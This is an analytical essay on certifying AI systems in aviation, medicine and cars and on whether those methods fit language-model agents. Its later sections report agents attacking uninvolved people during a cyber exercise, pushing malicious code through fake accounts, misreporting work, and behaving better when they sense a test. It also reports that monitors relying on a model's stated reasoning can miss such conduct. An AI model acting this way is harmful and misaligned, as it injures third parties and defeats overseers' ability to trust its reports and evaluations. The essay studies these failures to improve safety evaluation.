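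Suppose a company sells a network that finds bleeding in brain scans from three models of scanner. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the network with scans from a fourth model, provided that the new version finds at least 92% of bleeds in 500 new scans from that model and does no worse on scans from the original three. The company could not release an update under the plan if it found only 91% of the bleeds. The plan also would not cover an update that added tumour detection, however well it scored.

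The value of such a plan depends on its tests. A company that checks ten successive updates on the same 500 scans may gradually tune the network to those scans. Durand would like to see similar plans in aviation, and told the panel described by Evans that there is a "sweet spot between static and self-learning systems". Regulators and industry would first have to agree on how to update a network safely.

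### Road vehicles

A neural network that processes a car's camera images can miss a pedestrian in deep shadow even when every part works as designed. ISO 26262, the older standard for automotive electronics, deals with malfunctions, so it does not cover this kind of failure. ISO 21448 (2022) covers it under "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse it.

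ISO 21448 classifies driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers reduce the known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it may drive. They look for unknown hazards with simulation, track tests and long drives on public roads. A pedestrian in shadow, for example, becomes a known hazard once a test car encounters one. This search could continue indefinitely, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

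ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI and is the car industry's closest equivalent to learning assurance. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, how data is chosen and checked, testing, and monitoring in use, and it brings the evidence together in an assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard requires.

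UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer writes a safety case, and the standard lists in detail what the case must consider, from unusual pedestrians to errors in the training data. It sets no minimum mileage or pass mark. An independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and sound, so the assessment depends heavily on the assessor's competence.

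These standards are voluntary unless a regulator adopts them. Japan, European countries and many others approve vehicles under UN regulations before sale. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety concept and development, and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The car must avoid every collision that a competent and careful driver could avoid.

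The regulation's guidance specifies this driver's reaction times and braking for the case where another car cuts in ahead. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. It reaches full braking, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, 0.6 seconds later. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before braking starts and by roughly another 9.5 metres before the two speeds match. A collision is therefore preventable if the initial gap was more than about 21 metres. The calculation is the same whether or not the software contains a neural network.

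In January 2026, the responsible UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, physical tests, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use.

The United States has no such approval at federal level, though states such as California require permits. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, which barely cover driving software, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can demand a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The fault was discovered on public roads, and Waymo fixed it with an update. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers are the best evidence any driverless fleet has produced,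 but the company collected the data after its cars had begun carrying passengers.

### Why the sectors accept different evidence

| Sector | Main evidence before use | Standard of comparison | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (EASA) | Records of the whole development, with test results | Tolerable failure rate of the function | Repeat the affected steps and obtain approval |
| Medical devices (FDA) | Test of the finished device on patients' data | A device already on sale, or a target set before the trial | No new submission if the change follows an authorised plan |
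| Cars (UN) | Audit of the manufacturer, track and road tests | A competent and careful driver | The authority decides whether the approval still holds |
| Cars (US, federal) | The manufacturer's own certification | No unreasonable risk | No approval; recall if a fault appears |

Much of the difference comes from how common the failures are. A screening system that misses 13% of cases will miss about 26 in a trial with 200 ill patients, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points. An aircraft function whose failure is classed as major is allowed to fail about once in 100,000 hours, and showing this by testing alone takes 300,000 hours without a failure. Aviation authorities ask for development records partly because they cannot measure the failure rate directly, as the FDA can with a few hundred patients.

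The standard of comparison matters just as much. Doctors miss diseases and drivers crash, so a network can be far from perfect and still be an improvement. In an airliner, it is compared with conventional equipment that hardly ever fails, and EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. EASA also accepts that some AI applications bring a safety benefit that conventional methods could not. The fair comparison for a runway alert may be with an aircraft without one, which is closer to the FDA's reasoning about people whose eyes nobody examines.

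Regulators also differ in how much evidence they can leave until a system is in use. A car can usually stop at the roadside, and a radiologist can look at the scan again, but an aircraft on final approach has a few seconds to respond and perhaps 200 people on board. Aviation regulators therefore have reason to require strict evidence before use, though less so for systems that only advise. A large fleet can fly those 300,000 hours within weeks, so authorities could soon learn much from the first approved networks.

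Every normal landing tests whether Embraer's system stays silent when it should, so false alarms will show up quickly. Very few landings will test whether the warning comes when the crew needs it, because aircraft are rarely about to run off the end of the runway.

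## Does learning assurance work for large general-purpose models?

The only job of the networks in Embraer's warning system is to help predict whether an aircraft can stop on the remaining runway. A large language model can summarise a contract, write a program or plan a holiday. Companies increasingly use such models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, browsing the web and sending messages. Learning assurance relies on five assumptions about a network, and such an agent fits none of them well.

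| Presupposition | Landing network | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| A defined function | Locate the runway's corners | Whatever the next instruction asks for |
| A bounded ODD | Stated ranges for eight parameters | Any text, plus whatever the agent finds as it works |
| Known training data | Images with recorded origins and checked labels | Trillions of tokens, mostly undisclosed |
| A fixed model | Frozen weights | Weights that can be frozen, but behaviour that also depends on instructions, tools and earlier text |
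| An agreed measure of error | Distance in pixels from the true corner | Often a judgement about a long record of actions |

Even a clear task is not a defined function. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with several models, and in ten of them an agent acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. Nine of the ten involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to an outsider's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. The goal was precise, but nobody can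 list every unacceptable way of reaching it, and the agents in these runs lacked what the Overarching Properties call innocuity.

The ODD is a problem because nobody has a small set of parameters that describes text inputs. A camera also produces more images than anyone could test, but engineers can describe those images with a few parameters such as distance and weather. An agent also influences its own inputs, because each page it opens leads to others.

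People can even be wrong about where an agent is working. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one case, which dated from January and came to light in August. A wider search of 481 million records found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

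Even when a supplier discloses the training data, the dataset is too large for the checks EASA asks for. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Someone reading five tokens a second without a break would need about 98,000 years to read them all.

A customer who downloads an open model can keep the same weights for years, but an agent's behaviour depends less on its weights than a camera network's does. It also depends on the agent's instructions, its tools and the record of what it has done so far. When that record grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary. Most agents also generate text partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. A team would have to put all of this under configuration control to know what it had tested.

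Measuring a model's error often means judging whether a long piece of work is acceptable, and the model's own account of the work can mislead the person judging it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on programming tasks. Some cases that the automatic grader flagged as cheating looked like false alarms because the model described an honest solution, but closer inspection showed that the numbers in the description differed from those in the code.

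### EASA's position on language models

In Issue 02, EASA left language models to later issues. The proposed Issue 03 brings them into scope, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. Issue 03 covers AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts and treats artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any job, as beyond what anyone can certify at present. The essay also says EASA would allow off-the-shelf language models under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. The limits make sense because the objectives for reused models require evidence about data and training, which a buyer usually cannot get from the supplier.

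A language model fits this scope only if the developer defines a specific task for it. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a maintenance tool but not as a general assistant in the cockpit.

EASA's research on such uses is at an early stage. A 2025 EASA agenda lists a partnership study with Lufthansa Group on a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model, but no results appear to be public. Ryan reports that research into language models was also on the programme of EASA's September 2026 AI conference.

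### Testing only one use

Suppose an airline wants a similar assistant that reads a mechanic's description of a fault and picks one of 200 repair procedures from the manual. This narrower task restores most of the conditions that learning assurance assumes. The function is defined, an answer is either right or wrong, and the airline can freeze the model and its instructions together. The airline can also build a test set from its own fault reports, using only those written after the supplier finished training, so that the model cannot have memorised them.

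If the model picks the wrong procedure for 60 of 3,000 independent reports, its long-run error rate is between about 1.5% and 2.6%. This range doesn't depend on the model's size. For a narrow use like the airline's, testing only that use can be enough to establish how often the model is wrong.

The test is not enough to establish what else the model might do. The fault description is free text, and language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they process. An ordinary program should therefore reject any output that is not one of the 200 procedures. The worst result is then a wrong procedure, and safety engineers can examine the consequences of each one. Telling the model to answer only with a procedure would not give the same protection. If the airline later lets the model order parts or edit maintenance records, the old test provides almost no evidence about the new risks.

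Human checking can reduce the work further. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that a tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A mechanic who compares every suggestion with the manual might meet this condition. But at a 2% error rate, the mechanic would see about 49 correct suggestions for each wrong one, and may stop checking carefully.

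### Evaluations, system cards, outside assessments and safety cases

Developers of general-purpose models cannot complete the W-shaped process for every use, so they and outside evaluators publish other kinds of evidence. One kind is the capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do at its best. AISI's challenge was a capability evaluation, so AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters.

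Behaviour evaluations measure what a model does when it has the chance to do something it shouldn't. After the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In each, an agent had already failed at a cybersecurity challenge and could then attack an uninvolved software project. Another model simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the real internet. The GPT models in the results come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.

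| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver the attack | Main reason in its reasoning for not attacking | Runs in which its reasoning stated that tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful | 24% |
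| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | under 10% |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if doing so were easier. A pass mark based on the percentage alone would treat it the same as Opus 5.5.

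A system card is a developer's report on its own tests of a new model. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes an audit in which investigators used interpretability tools to see what the model was representing internally. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit's transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

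Outside assessments depend less on the developer's judgement, though they still need its cooperation. In October, AISI (2026) announced its investigation of the July incident, for which a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic shared complete transcripts, including the reasoning that models write out as they work. The independent evaluator METR is to review the same material.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the worst run from just before the attack. They had the software summarise the record up to that point, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Starting from each edited summary, they had Mythos 5 continue the task for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

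After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but even 3% is high when the model has been told not to attack. Five of the six other models in the replays also frequently attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, a developer cannot rely on a model's answers about right and wrong to predict what it will do halfway through a difficult task.

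Safety cases are meant to combine such evidence into an argument. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one for the risk that a model secretly works against its developers. They argued that a model cannot do this successfully if it is poor at evading oversight and knows little about its own situation. They used five tests to measure how well models evade oversight and eleven to measure what models know about their situation, and found no concerning level of either ability in the models of the time. The argument is clear enough to check, but it no longer holds once a model passes the tests.

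### Models that recognise tests

A landing network processes a recorded image exactly as it would process the same image in flight. A language model may pick up signs that a situation is artificial, and then behave better than it would in ordinary use. The measured rate of misbehaviour is

*m* = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

where *r* is the share of tests that the model recognises, *a* is its rate of misbehaviour in those tests and *b* its rate in the others. Suppose it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and does so 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators measure 5%. If a later version recognises 90%, they measure 1%, although its behaviour in unrecognised situations is exactly as bad as before. Running 100,000 tests would reduce the statistical margin on that 1% to about 0.06 percentage points without bringing the result any closer to 10%.

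This could explain part of the improvement in the AISI scenarios. Mythos 5's output mentioned a possible alignment test, which checks whether a model stays within its intended limits, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models, which attacked rarely or never, were much more aware that they might be in such a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement is real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the improvement comes from better training or from models recognising the test.

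An experiment can separate the two by changing only what the model is told. peralice took a task in which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather obvious trap, so the size of the effect may differ on other tasks. The 34% may also underestimate cheating in ordinary use, because the model could have suspected a test even without the line.

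Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a wider set of traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. It also cheated in a task that had an exploitable flaw but was not designed as a trap. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 is about as willing as Opus 5.5 to misreport its work and exploit weak grading, so its better score comes partly from spotting traps.

A model that recognises a test might become more careful, or it might take more risks because it concludes that nothing real is at stake, so the system card's 43% does not show how serious the problem is. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so readers of the card most need to know how much its behaviour differs.

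Mistaking reality for a test is also dangerous. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason that models gave for such conclusions. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. Every invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewards finishing the task too strongly, but they had no access to training details that could confirm this.

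Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that the situation was simulated, because models sometimes write this in real use too. Good behaviour deserves much less weight when the model recognises that it is being tested. More realistic simulations would help, but evaluators are already struggling to make them. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much.

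### The case for extending learning assurance

Many learning assurance practices could improve the evidence about general-purpose models without new theory. Evaluators could fix their pass marks in advance, keep the final scenarios hidden from the developers and record every change to a model's instructions and tools. The troubleshooting example shows that a developer can go further when a model has a narrow use. The model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested if the test consists of real fault reports in their usual format, because nothing in them distinguishes the test from normal use.

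EASA's proposed Issue 03 includes an idea that could help with broader uses. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, developers could run a system in "shadow operations", where they give it real inputs and collect data on how it performs. Mistakes do no harm if nobody acts on the outputs. This suits a system that answers one question at a time. An agent is harder to shadow because its second step depends on the effects of its first. If it writes an email that is never delivered, someone has to simulate the reply, so the agent no longer receives only real inputs.

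The strongest evidence that learning assurance can extend to large general-purpose models is still indirect, because it comes from single-purpose networks such as Embraer's. No authority appears to have approved a language model for a safety-related function on an aircraft.

### The case for a different kind of argument

One argument against extending the methods to general-purpose models is that a test score estimates future errors only if future inputs resemble the test inputs. People who want to misuse a model choose inputs to make it fail, and may try thousands. A failure that affects one random request in ten million would be negligible in a landing system, but an attacker who finds one in a general-purpose model can repeat it at will. An ODD is written in advance, so it cannot cover all the inputs attackers will think of.

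In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments that a safety case could use instead. One is that the model cannot cause serious harm. Recent results suggest that such arguments do not stay valid for long. In the AISI scenarios, the share of runs with an attempted attack rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, and Järviniemi and colleagues think that growing ability may explain part of the rise. Astra's frequent statements that its tools were fake make the 32% figure harder to interpret.

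Another argument is that the model is trustworthy and would not cause harm even if it could. This argument depends almost entirely on behavioural evidence, which is less reliable if the model can recognise when it is being tested. In an account of its sabotage tests, AISI adds that a sophisticated model might misbehave only when it is confident of success. Evaluators would then see nothing wrong until the model had a real opportunity to misbehave.

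A third argument is that controls can prevent harm even if the model misbehaves, much as runtime assurance does for a camera network. The controls should not depend on the model's own explanations. In an incident at Anthropic similar to AISI's, Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning seemed to justify them. AISI discovered its own incident from unusual data transfers leaving its systems and contained it within about an hour of discovery.

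Network rules and access permissions are ordinary software, so engineers can assure them with established methods. This makes the third argument the most promising for agents with few permissions. A troubleshooting agent that can only read manuals has few ways to do harm. If its job requires email, internet access and permission to change code, its designers have to block every harmful use of these while allowing the useful ones, so they again face the problem of defining the agent's function.
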